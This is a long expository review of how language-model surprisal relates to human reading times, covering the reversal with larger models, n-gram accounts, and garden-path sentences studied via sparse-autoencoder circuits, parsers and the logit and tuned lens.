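One of the six collections, the Provo corpus, includes cloze responses for every word, so cloze surprisal could be compared directly with surprisal from GPT-2. GPT-2 surprisal predicted reading times better on every measure, and reliably so for gaze duration. This may be because GPT-2 gives finer estimates of low probabilities, so the result doesn't show that its predictions are closer to a reader's own than other people's guesses are. There is also some doubt about whether guessing a word at leisure draws on the same processes as reading one.

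### Measuring predictive power

The standard test compares two regressions. The baseline predicts each word's reading time from factors other than its predictability in context, such as its length and frequency, and usually includes properties of the preceding words to account for spillover. The full regression adds surprisal. The language model's predictive power is the difference in log-likelihood between the two regressions, which measures how much more probable the full regression makes the recorded reading times.

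Suppose a reader spent 220 milliseconds on "butter". The baseline regression predicted 240, and the full regression, which also accounts for "butter" being easy to predict, gave 225. If both regressions have a residual standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the log-likelihood for this word improves by (20² − 5²) ÷ (2 × 50²) = 0.075. This improvement is tiny, and it is negative for words where surprisal makes the prediction worse, so researchers sum or average it over many thousands of words.

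An extra predictor can improve a regression's fit to the data it was estimated on just by capturing noise. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) therefore fitted both regressions to one part of the data and compared them on another. The baseline regression used the word's length, frequency and position in the sentence, and the previous word's length, frequency and reading time.

The result depends on what the baseline includes. If it leaves out word frequency, for example, some of the effect of frequency is wrongly attributed to surprisal. Studies use different baselines, so their scores are not directly comparable. Comparisons between models within a study are safer because the baseline stays the same.

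### Why better models came to predict reading times worse

In early studies, the models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal in bits. A model with an average surprisal of 5 bits has a perplexity of 32, which is equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely words each time. In 2018 Goodkind and Bicknell compared several n-gram models and recurrent networks and found that predictions of reading time improved linearly as perplexity fell.

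The pattern reversed with larger transformers. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Oh and Schuler tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In all three families, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and predictions got worse with each increase in size. Their baseline did not include word frequency, but an earlier analysis of GPT-2 by Oh, Clark and Schuler included it and found the same decline. Shain and colleagues later reported that GPT-2 small predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

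Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from the larger models predicted reading times worst for names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability of almost 1, so its surprisal is close to zero and the regression predicts a very short reading time. But people take longer to read names than common nouns such as "singer", perhaps because a name brings so much to mind. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern. For these words, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models.

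These errors also affect the predicted reading times of other words through the regression. Because a larger model's surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit to account for the same reading times. Suppose it assigns 3 milliseconds per bit for a small model and 4 for a large one. If both models give a word like "must" about 3 bits of surprisal, its predicted delay is 9 milliseconds with the small model and 12 with the large one. The regression therefore overestimates the time readers spend on grammatical words when it uses the larger model, even though the two models' surprisals for those words are nearly the same.

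The amount of training mattered as much as size. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight Pythia models, whose developers had trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies along the way. Most of the models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. Their predictions then got worse, and by the end of training, the larger the model, the worse its predictions were. But when Oh and Schuler trained their own miniature transformers, they found that below a certain size, smaller models predicted reading times less well.

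Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) linked the two findings to word frequency in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They sorted the words of four reading datasets into fifths by frequency. In every dataset, the tendency of larger models to fit reading times worse was strongest for the rarest fifth. Copies of the Pythia models saved during training show that all sizes learn common words first and start with much the same predictions. Learning rarer words at first improves the fit to reading times, but the models keep getting better at predicting those words long after the fit has peaked, and larger models improve more. The models train on orders of magnitude more text than any person encounters, so they can learn what follows a phrase that most readers have never seen.

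Large models may also benefit from their access to earlier text. A transformer can use any token within its window, whereas a reader forgets most of the exact wording. Oh and colleagues tested this by cutting the context to the most recent 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The surprisal of rare words rose most in the larger models, so they must have relied more on distant words. Even with nine tokens, the larger models predicted rare words better, so recall of earlier text can explain only part of their advantage. The rest comes from stronger associations between nearby words.

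Studies disagree about whether limiting a model's context improves its fit to reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues found in 2022 that it did, and later researchers have built models with limited memory on the same principle. But *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found that the longest contexts gave the best fit overall on the OneStop data. GPT-2 Medium also predicted reading times better than GPT-2 Small, contrary to the usual result. This suggests that the best model size depends on the dataset, but both models are small, so it isn't evidence that the largest models would do well.

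A more mundane explanation would be that large models saw the experimental texts during training. Shain and colleagues raised this possibility for GPT-3, since all the texts they used are available online. It probably isn't the main cause, because *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites work in which the reversal persisted after researchers removed such overlaps from the training text. The reversal applies only to a model's final predictions. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that probabilities taken from the inner layers of large models fit human data about as well as those from small models.

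### Reading times and short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, which a transformer learns early in training and then moves beyond. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts a word from counts of such sequences. If "with" occurs a million times in a collection of text and "with butter" 500 times, the bigram (two-word) probability of "butter" after "with" is 1 in 2,000, and its surprisal is about 11 bits. The rest of the sentence doesn't affect either value. A unigram probability is just the word's frequency, regardless of context.

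Michaelov and Levy's argument starts from the speed of reading, since the eyes have usually left a word before its N400 peaks. They calculate that within about 450 milliseconds of first looking at a word, while its N400 is still under way, a reader has usually started preparing to leave the next word too. The identity of the last word or two could determine when the eyes move on, but it is hard to see how a full interpretation of the sentence could.

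In their first experiment, Michaelov and Levy calculated surprisal from sequences of one to five words in six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens. They compared these values with eye movements from the Provo corpus of 55 short passages. Surprisal from one- and two-word sequences generally correlated best with reading time, and longer sequences did progressively worse. More text slightly improved the correlations for one- and two-word sequences but tended to lower them for longer ones.

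They then turned to transformers. For each saved copy of each model, they calculated how closely its surprisals correlated with n-gram surprisals and how closely they correlated with reading times. The final step was to correlate these two sets of correlations across the copies. A value near 1 means that the more a model's predictions resemble those of an n-gram model, the better they track reading times. They did this for ten Pythia models, 22 Gemstone models and an open replication of GPT-2, and added the GECO corpus, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel. For gaze duration the values were:

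| Models | Reading data | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

A value of 0.993 means that, over the course of training, the Pythia models' fit to reading times rises and falls almost exactly in step with their resemblance to a bigram model. It does not mean that bigrams explain nearly all the variation in reading times. The two measures would agree to some extent anyway, since almost any two measures of learning will rise together as an untrained model starts to learn. The later decline in both is stronger evidence of a link. Earlier work by Michaelov and colleagues had found that the Pythia models most resemble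 bigram and trigram models after around two billion tokens of training, the point at which Oh and Schuler found the best fit to reading times.

Michaelov and Levy also used plain correlations, which don't control for word length and frequency as the standard test does. Word length may therefore explain part of the simplest n-grams' success. The missing controls can't explain the reversal, because Oh and colleagues found it with both length and frequency in the baseline. But the experiments don't show how much bigrams would add after controlling for length and frequency.

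McDonald and Shillcock reported in 2003 that bigram probability predicted how long people looked at words in newspaper articles. Levy cautioned that readers need not be tracking pairs of words, since they might have far more refined expectations that happen to correlate with bigrams. That argument is weaker now. If readers' expectations resembled those of a well-trained transformer, further training should bring the model closer to their reading times, but it moves the model further away. Readers could still have refined expectations of a different kind, or have them too late to affect their eye movements.

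These findings are compatible with surprisal theory, which concerns the reader's probabilities rather than a model's. A reader who predicted each word only from the previous one could still slow down in proportion to that word's surprisal. But Levy's derivation would be harder to apply to such a reader, because it concerns beliefs about the structure of a whole sentence. Natural reading times support a fairly modest overlap between people and language models, in that both are sensitive to which words tend to follow which. They give little reason to think that readers draw on the rest of what a large transformer uses to predict the next word.

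Michaelov and Levy note that distant words can affect reading, and they do not claim that people predict only from short sequences. They also note that more powerful models are better at predicting other measures of language processing. Michaelov and Bergen found this for the N400 in 2026, so the reversal may have more to do with how the eyes move than with how people understand a sentence. The influence of distant context is also hard to detect in ordinary prose, because writers try to be easy to follow. Psycholinguists therefore write sentences that are difficult at a known point, such as garden-path sentences. For garden-path sentences, surprisal from standard language models predicts a much smaller slowdown than people show.

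## Garden-path sentences in readers and in models

A garden-path sentence is grammatical, but its opening words suggest a reading that a later word rules out. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most people at first read "the baby" as the object of "dressed", but it has to be the subject of "played". According to *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, the first reading can depend on the complexity of the structure, the frequency of the verb form and how plausible it is that someone would dress a baby.

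Most experiments use one of three constructions. Each has a label that gives the tempting reading first and the correct one second.

| Construction | Example | Tempting reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR (main verb / reduced relative clause) | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl gave food to the lamb | Someone gave the girl lamb to eat, and she remained calm |
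| NP/Z (noun phrase / zero complement) | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb remained calm |
| NP/S (noun phrase / sentential complement) | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl came across the lamb | The girl found that the lamb remained calm |

These examples come from a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. In all three, "remained" is the disambiguating word. Adding "who was" before "fed", a comma after "attacked", or "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time that readers spend on "remained" and the words just after it when the addition is missing. MV/RR sentences slow readers down most and NP/S sentences least. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) cites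 several studies for this ranking.

### One reading or several

After "While Anna dressed the baby", both readings are still possible. In a serial account, the reader holds only one and looks for another if it fails. In a parallel account, the reader holds both, giving more weight to the likelier one, and "played" shifts the weight. Surprisal theory is usually understood as a parallel account, since it derives how difficult a word is to process from the size of that shift. In 1996, Jurafsky proposed a compromise in which readers hold several readings but drop the least probable ones, and a garden path is a sentence whose correct reading they have dropped. All three accounts predict a slowdown at "played", so the slowdown alone is not evidence for one over the others.

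Psycholinguists also disagree about what readers do once "played" has ruled out their first reading. Readers might repair the structure they have built, making "the baby" the subject of "played" instead of the object of "dressed" and keeping the rest, or they might analyse the words afresh. In this debate, "reanalysis" refers only to the second process, although psycholinguists otherwise use the word for any revision of a failed reading.

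In experiments that Christianson and colleagues published in 2001, people who had read garden-path sentences often gave answers that fitted only the reading they should have abandoned. For example, readers often say yes when asked whether Anna had dressed the baby. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* describes two explanations. Readers may never finish revising the structure, so it stays partly wrong. Or they may reach the right structure but fail to suppress the meaning they took from the wrong one. More recent work favours failed suppression, which would mean that a wrong answer is poor evidence of a wrong structure.

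### Searching a model for both readings

A system could give "was" a low probability after "After the politician signed the bill" either because it represents only the wrong reading or because it represents both and favours the wrong one. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined the internal workings of the very small Pythia-70m and Google's larger Gemma-2-2b to distinguish these cases.

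Hanna and Mueller began with 72 sentences, 24 of each construction, and cut them off just before the disambiguating word. If the model continues "After the politician signed the bill" with a comma, it has treated the bill as what the politician signed, and if it continues with "was", as the subject of a new clause. They also changed the verb to make unambiguous versions. "Rejected" needs an object, which forces the tempting first reading, while "arrived" cannot take one, which forces the second.

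Pythia-70m's probabilities moved in the right direction when the verb changed. With the ambiguous verbs, it gave a higher probability to the tempting reading in NP/Z and MV/RR sentences and to the correct reading in NP/S sentences, which are also the easiest for people. However, the test depends on the probabilities of only two next tokens. In unambiguous MV/RR sentences, both were improbable, and the most probable next token was "to", which is compatible with either reading. Hanna and Mueller therefore left MV/RR sentences out of their main analysis of the model's internals.

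The next step was to find parts of the model that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and for this they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state x from a long list of numbers f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₁

The autoencoder learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many numbers at once. Each position in f is a feature, its value is the feature's activation, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds to the state. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The autoencoders for Pythia-70m had 32,768 features each. The researchers worked out what a feature responds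 to by reading the passages that activated it most.

A feature may respond to objects without having any influence on the model's next word. Hanna and Mueller therefore estimated each feature's causal effect on the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. Ablating the features one at a time, by setting each to zero, would have taken far too many runs, so they used an approximation:

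effect of a feature ≈ its activation × the slope of the difference with respect to that activation

If a feature has an activation of 2, and the difference rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.2. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features. The slope often changes between zero and the feature's actual activation, which can make the estimate inexact, so Hanna and Mueller averaged the slopes at a series of points in that range.

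Hanna and Mueller kept every feature with an effect above 0.1, together with the strongest connections between features. These form a circuit, a set of connected parts that should account for the model's choice. The circuit for NP/Z sentences had 65 features and the one for NP/S sentences had 155. The researchers labelled all these features by hand, because they had found language models bad at labelling grammatical ones.

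Most of the features, especially in the lowest layers, detected particular words. One responded only to "the" and affected the model's preference between readings, even though that word does not indicate which reading is correct. The upper layers had features that a grammarian would recognise, including detectors for subjects, objects and places where a subordinate clause could end. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "bill" on the tempting reading and at "signed" on the correct one, so a detector for clause endings distinguishes them. Some features had no discernible meaning.

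### Reversing the preferred reading

Hanna and Mueller checked the labels by clamping the features, which means fixing them at chosen values while the model runs. At the word "bill", they set Pythia-70m's subject detectors to 2 and its object detectors to 0. They also set the clause-ending detectors to 2 at "signed" and 0 at "bill". These changes made the model prefer "was" to the comma, while clamping the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing. The opposite intervention made the model prefer the tempting reading of NP/S sentences. Both interventions also worked on a dataset of nearly 8,000 sentences per construction.

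The evidence from Gemma-2-2b is less clear. For NP/S sentences, clamping raised the probability of the full stop, which indicates the tempting reading, from about 5 in a million to 4 in a thousand, and cut the probability of "was" to about 1 in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but more than 99 per cent of the probability was now on other tokens. The clamping may have switched the model to the tempting reading, or it may just have disrupted its processing of the sentence.

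Hanna and Mueller also used the labelled features to test whether the model holds one reading or several. In the upper layers of Pythia-70m, features for both readings were active on ambiguous sentences, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. Since a typical feature is inactive on almost all text, this suggests that the model represents both readings. They also trained probes to recover the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun. In every layer but the last, the probes gave each reading a moderate probability. This is weaker evidence, because the probes gave some probability to the wrong reading even when the sentence was unambiguous.

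This looks more like parallel than serial parsing. But in a parallel parser, evidence for one reading counts against the other. Hanna and Mueller point out that representing two readings is different from representing them as mutually exclusive, and they did not find a mechanism that selects between them.

Their circuits are also far from complete. The standard check is called faithfulness, and it compares the circuit with the full model:

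faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with no features) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with no features)

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference between the two continuations. The NP/S circuit scored 0.20, so it reproduced only a fifth of that preference. The NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, so it produced a preference more than three times as strong as the full model's, probably because it lacks many features that push the other way. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and over 1,000 in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand.

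The clamping results still hold despite these scores. Hanna and Mueller clamped features in the full model, so the subject and object detectors do influence its preference, even if other things do too. But the scores rule out any estimate of how much of the preference comes from grammar and how much from cues such as the presence of "the". They also weaken any conclusion that the model does *not* use a certain kind of feature.

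### After the ambiguity is resolved

Hanna and Mueller reached a negative conclusion about repair and reanalysis. They gave the models complete sentences followed by yes/no questions, such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" followed by "Did the boy feed the chicken?" They defined repair as answering with the help of the subject and object features the model computed earlier, and reanalysis as ignoring those features and working from the words, perhaps building new grammatical features along the way.

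Pythia-70m scored 50 per cent because it gave the same answer to every question. Gemma-2-2b answered 83 per cent correctly for NP/S sentences and 71 per cent for NP/Z sentences, so Hanna and Mueller looked for the circuit behind its answers and compared it with the circuit behind its next-word predictions. Of all the features in either circuit, 0 per cent appeared in both for NP/S sentences and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z sentences. The features that most influenced its answers had little to do with grammar. Several promoted "Yes" and were most active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller concluded that the model was doing neither repair nor reanalysis in the way people are thought to.

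Gemma's prediction circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23, so the features it does reuse could be among the many missing from those circuits. But removing the ten strongest features on either side of the prediction circuit left accuracy on NP/S questions unchanged and moved accuracy on NP/Z questions by 2 points at most. Gemma can evidently answer without its most important prediction features. These results don't show what it does at the disambiguating word, which is the moment that theories of repair and reanalysis are mainly about. A model could revise its reading at "smiled" and still answer the later question by a shortcut.

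Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured how a garden-path sentence affects the text that follows, without using questions. A transformer computes the state of each token once. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", it computes the states of "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and cannot revise them afterwards. Later tokens may carry a corrected analysis, but attention can still retrieve the old states.

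After the deer sentence, Ding gave the models the words "While the nurse washed the baby" and compared two positions for the comma. A comma after "baby" makes the baby the object of "washed", whereas a comma after "washed" makes it the subject of a new clause. To isolate the abandoned reading from the effects of punctuation and of the verb, Ding used four versions of the first sentence:

leftover effect = ("hunted" without a comma − "slept" without a comma) − ("hunted" with a comma − "slept" with a comma)

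"Sleep" cannot take "the deer" as its object, so only "hunted" without a comma leads the model into the wrong reading. The abandoned reading had a positive leftover effect in all 22 models in this test. On average, it roughly doubled the odds that the model would treat "the baby" as an object, which is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. When Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the largest models, almost all of the effect disappeared. The states after "ran" had a separate effect that favoured the corrected structure.

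This is similar to the idea that people reach the right structure but fail to suppress the wrong meaning, since the model also keeps both the old analysis and the correction. The reason is probably different, though, because transformers are designed to keep an exact copy of their earlier states, and readers have no such record.

### The size of the slowdown

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether surprisal can fully account for the garden-path effect. They collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, who read garden-path sentences mixed with ordinary ones. They used the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. If surprisal theory is right, the same rate should hold for garden-path sentences.

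Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, work through the calculation for MV/RR sentences. Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words when the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. Predicting 300 milliseconds at this rate would require a difference of 150 bits, which means the words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the control.

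The shortfall varies with the construction and the words researchers measure. Yoshida and colleagues found that, for the word right after "remained", GPT-2 small predicted 7 per cent of the human slowdown in MV/RR sentences, 15 per cent in NP/Z and 19 per cent in NP/S. It also ranked the constructions in the wrong order of difficulty, with NP/Z as the hardest.

This has two possible explanations. GPT-2's probabilities may differ from a human reader's, in which case surprisal theory could still be right. Or readers may have difficulty that no set of word probabilities would predict.

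### Keeping fewer readings

If a model could hold more readings at once than a reader can, their probabilities for the next word would differ. For a reader who holds only the tempting reading of "The girl fed the lamb", "remained" is almost impossible as the next word, but it is only unlikely for a model that gives even a tenth of its weight to the correct reading.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, proved that considering fewer possible structures at once enlarges the garden-path effect. A particle filter represents a reader's uncertainty with a fixed number of guesses about the sentence's structure, called particles. After each word, it weights the guesses by how well they predicted that word and draws a new set at random according to those weights, so an unlikely structure can be lost by chance.

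The probabilities from one of their illustrations show why this matters. The context favours the wrong structure by 0.8 to 0.2, and the next word has a probability of 0.004 under the wrong structure and 0.5 under the right one. A reader who holds both structures gives the word a probability of

0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.103

which is 3.3 bits of surprisal. Now suppose each reader holds only one structure. Four in five hold the wrong one and have a surprisal of 8 bits, and one in five holds the right one and has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the average is 6.6 bits. The average probability across readers hasn't changed, but the logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily. In a control context that favours the right structure by 0.8 to 0.2, the same calculation raises surprisal from 1.3 bits to 2.4. The garden-path effect, which is the difference between the two contexts, therefore grows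 from about 2 bits to about 4.

The proof also implies that a garden path gets harder to escape as the ambiguous stretch gets longer, because each extra word is another chance to lose the right structure. Psycholinguists call this effect digging in. A reader who held every structure would show it only if the extra words carried some information. Maina-Kilaas and Levy assumed that these words carry none, to isolate the effect of redrawing. They did not fit their model to reading times.

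Timkey and colleagues tested whether the enlargement is big enough. Researchers can't set the number of readings in a standard language model, so the team used recurrent neural network grammars, which jointly predict the next word and the next step in building a sentence's tree. At each word, a search procedure kept only the most probable trees, and the team varied the number kept from 1 to 1,000. They trained 20 models, using two collections of text and two strategies for building trees.

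Keeping fewer trees increased the predicted garden-path effect, which was generally largest with 2 to 10 trees. It was smallest with a single tree, because the models then parsed so badly that "remained" was about as surprising in the control sentences as in the garden-path sentences. But no setting predicted a slowdown close to the human one. Timkey and colleagues then removed by hand every tree with the correct reading, which forced the model into the wrong one, and the predictions were still far too small.

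The problem is that the models gave "remained" too high a probability even in the forced condition, where only the wrong reading was available and the word was ungrammatical. Timkey and colleagues argue that a particle filter would not help, because it changes only which structures are available, not how probable a word is under each. Maina-Kilaas and Levy's proof allows an exception, because the expected surprisal becomes infinite if a structure that some readers hold gives the word a probability of zero. But an infinite surprisal does not predict a delay of 300 milliseconds any better than 4 bits does. People usually carry on reading after an impossible word, and a theory that gives the word zero probability has to explain what they do next.

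A fixed limit on the number of parses also fits the data for ordinary sentences poorly. The models predicted reading times for these sentences better when they kept more parses, with little further improvement beyond about 25. If people can hold only a handful of parses, models with the same limit should do best on both kinds of sentence. Timkey and colleagues conclude that an additional mechanism, such as reanalysis, is needed to explain the whole garden-path effect. They suggest that surprisal might still measure the ordinary difficulty of processing a word, and that a sudden spike in surprisal might trigger reanalysis.

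### Training a model on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues defended the other possibility, that surprisal theory is right and GPT-2's probabilities are wrong. They adjusted those probabilities, rather than limiting the model, by training it further on the benchmark's garden-path sentences until its surprisals predicted people's reading times. In early trials, the model could inflate the predicted slowdown by lowering the surprisal of all the other words, which raised the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal. The researchers therefore penalised the model for changing that number.

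They always tested the model on sentences, ambiguous verbs and critical words that it had not seen in training. For the word after "remained", GPT-2 small now predicted 73 per cent of the human slowdown in MV/RR and NP/Z sentences and 83 per cent in NP/S sentences. It also ranked the three constructions correctly. A model trained on MV/RR sentences alone predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S sentences, up from 9.6 before training, so it had learned something more general than how to treat one construction.

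This mostly did not harm the model's other abilities. Its predictions of reading times for three collections of ordinary text improved, though it became worse at predicting the text itself, with perplexity rising from 53 to 80 on one collection. Its accuracy on a test of grammar fell slightly, from 82 to 80 per cent.

Yoshida and colleagues call this an existence proof that a language model's surprisal can predict most of the garden-path effect as well as ordinary reading times. This is a reply to critics who had taken the repeated failure of language models as strong evidence against surprisal theory. But it does not show that readers have the same probabilities as the model, because the model learned them from the reading times that the theory is supposed to explain, and people do not learn what to expect from data on other people's reading times.

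The researchers recognised that if further training can produce whatever probabilities the data require, no reading time could count against surprisal theory. To see whether their method could fit anything, they applied it to an effect that most psycholinguists attribute to memory. Readers are slower at "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", although surprisal predicts the opposite. After training, the best model captured only 22 per cent of this slowdown, and in most cases the models' predictions for ordinary text got worse. This is reassuring, but the comparison is not quite fair, because they left the surprisal of the preceding words out of the regression for this test and included it for the garden-path test. They also leave open whether more training data would remove the limit.

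They suggest two ways to make surprisal theory easier to refute. One is to restrict the source of the probabilities, for instance to models trained on ordinary text in roughly the quantity a person encounters. That might rule out the model they trained on reading times. The other is to claim that the brain represents the competing structures and their probabilities, which neuroscientists could in principle check. Surprisal theory and reanalysis would then be direct rivals, because a reader who already holds the correct structure would not need to build it later. Without that claim, both could be true, with surprisal describing how large the difficulty is and reanalysis describing the process that causes it.

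### Measuring the change in structure alone

Zhou and colleagues kept the idea that difficulty comes from changing one's beliefs but narrowed down which beliefs count. In Levy's derivation, a reader's update equals surprisal because the beliefs cover the words as well as the structure. Zhou and colleagues measure only the change in beliefs about structure, which they call the syntactic belief update. "The dog chased the table" is much more surprising than "The dog chased the cat", but the final noun completes the same structure in both, so the syntactic update is similar. When researchers measure the update by relative entropy, the two quantities are related as follows:

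surprisal = syntactic belief update + surprisal of the word that remains once the structure is known

To calculate the update, Zhou and colleagues trained a parser on sentences in which a blank replaced each word not yet read. In self-paced reading, people can likewise see from the dashes how many words are left. For "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, they compared the parser's probabilities for all possible trees after "The old man" with its probabilities after "The old man the". They measured the difference with a family of formulas called Rényi divergences:

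D = 1 ÷ (α − 1) × log₂ of the sum over trees of [new probability × (new probability ÷ old probability)^(α − 1)]

As α approaches 1, this measure becomes relative entropy, and higher values of α give more weight to changes among the most probable trees. If the probabilities of two trees switch from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the update is 2.5 bits with α close to 1 and 3.0 bits with α = 2.

The researchers compared this measure with ordinary surprisal and with an older measure, the surprisal of a word's grammatical category. Only the syntactic update matched the human order of difficulty, with NP/S easiest and MV/RR hardest. It kept this order when Zhou and colleagues estimated the exchange rate from ordinary sentences, and it predicted larger slowdowns than the other measures. Higher values of α came closer to the human data, which would make sense if readers track only the few most probable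 structures.

These results make it more plausible that readers slow down because they are revising the sentence's structure, but they don't establish it. The predicted slowdowns are still too small. Within a single construction, the syntactic update was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences people would find hardest. The evidence therefore rests largely on the ranking of three constructions. Only six rankings are possible, and Yoshida and colleagues' retrained model reproduced the human one with ordinary surprisal. The choice of grammar also matters. Zhou and colleagues report that in preliminary tests a closely related way of drawing the trees often failed to match the human pattern. A defender of surprisal could argue that Zhou and colleagues also had some freedom to fit the data.

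Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap might close if effort rises more than proportionally with the size of the update, so that doubling the update might, for example, more than double the reading time. A single process could then still cover all sentences, but this would require a new linking hypothesis. Eye movements give some reason to expect a separate process instead. In a 2025 study that Timkey and colleagues describe, surprisal could account for the garden-path effect in trials where readers did not go back to earlier words, but it drastically underpredicted how often they went back after reaching the disambiguating word. Rereading cannot be the whole explanation, because the people in Huang and colleagues' experiment slowed down by hundreds of milliseconds although self-paced reading gave them no way to look back. They may have gone over the earlier words in memory.

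## Model layers and the time course of reading

Researchers usually compute surprisal from a language model's last layer when they compare it with reading times. Earlier layers contain predictions too, though unfinished ones. A reader's understanding of a word also develops over time, and some measurements capture an earlier stage than others. Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed that these two sequences correspond, with early layers matching fast human responses and late layers matching slow ones.

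Researchers can test the analogy by finding the layer whose surprisal best predicts each human measurement. If the analogy holds, this layer should be shallower for gaze duration than for the N400, though nothing links a particular layer to a particular moment. Kuribayashi and colleagues also classify self-paced reading as a fast measure and the Maze task as a slow one, partly because readers have done more processing by the time they respond in the latter. Neuroscience News reports a similar order in brain recordings, where deeper layers match later activity.

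### Predictions from the middle of a model

The logit lens, which applies a model's output step to the state at a middle layer, comes from a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist and described it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. For layer l, the formula is:

prediction at layer l = softmax(LayerNorm(hₗ) × W)

Here hₗ is the state of the current token after layer l, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W is the output matrix. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction.

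A toy model shows how the favoured word can change on the way up. It has three layers, its states contain only two numbers, and it knows only three words. The score for "the" is twice the first number, the score for "butter" is twice the second, and the score for "socks" is minus the sum of both. Leaving out the rescaling, the lens might give these results at the end of "He spread the warm bread with":

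| Layer | State of "with" | Scores for the, butter, socks | P(the) | P(butter) | P(socks) | Surprisal of "butter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 0, −1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 3.1 bits |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | 2, 3, −2.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.5 bits |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 2, 4, −3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.2 bits |

After layer 1, the most likely next word is "the", which often follows "with" whatever the sentence is about. Layer 2 adds information about the bread, and "butter" becomes the most likely word. If the next word is "butter", its surprisal is 3.1 bits at the first layer and 0.2 bits at the last, and a researcher can test which value better predicts how long people look at the word.

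In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, the next ones words of the right part of speech, and later ones better guesses. For example, after a passage ending in "model with 175", the model's top prediction was first "million" and then a comma, though the text continued with "billion". Some predictions formed very late. When a sentence about the word "plasma" repeated its opening almost exactly, the model predicted the second "plasma" only in the last few layers.

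The logit lens works only if the middle layers store information in the same format as the last one. They often do, because each layer adds to a running total, but they don't have to. Suppose layer 1 of the toy model stored its two numbers in the opposite order, as (0, 1), and layer 2 switched them back. The final prediction would be the same, but the lens would give "butter" a probability of 0.84 after layer 1, even though that layer had not yet used any information about bread.

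The tuned lens corrects for such differences by translating each layer's state first:

prediction at layer l = softmax(LayerNorm(hₗ + Aₗhₗ + bₗ) × W)

Each layer has its own matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ. Researchers train them to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model or using any human data. In the toy example, training would produce a matrix that swaps the two numbers back. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while their method did.

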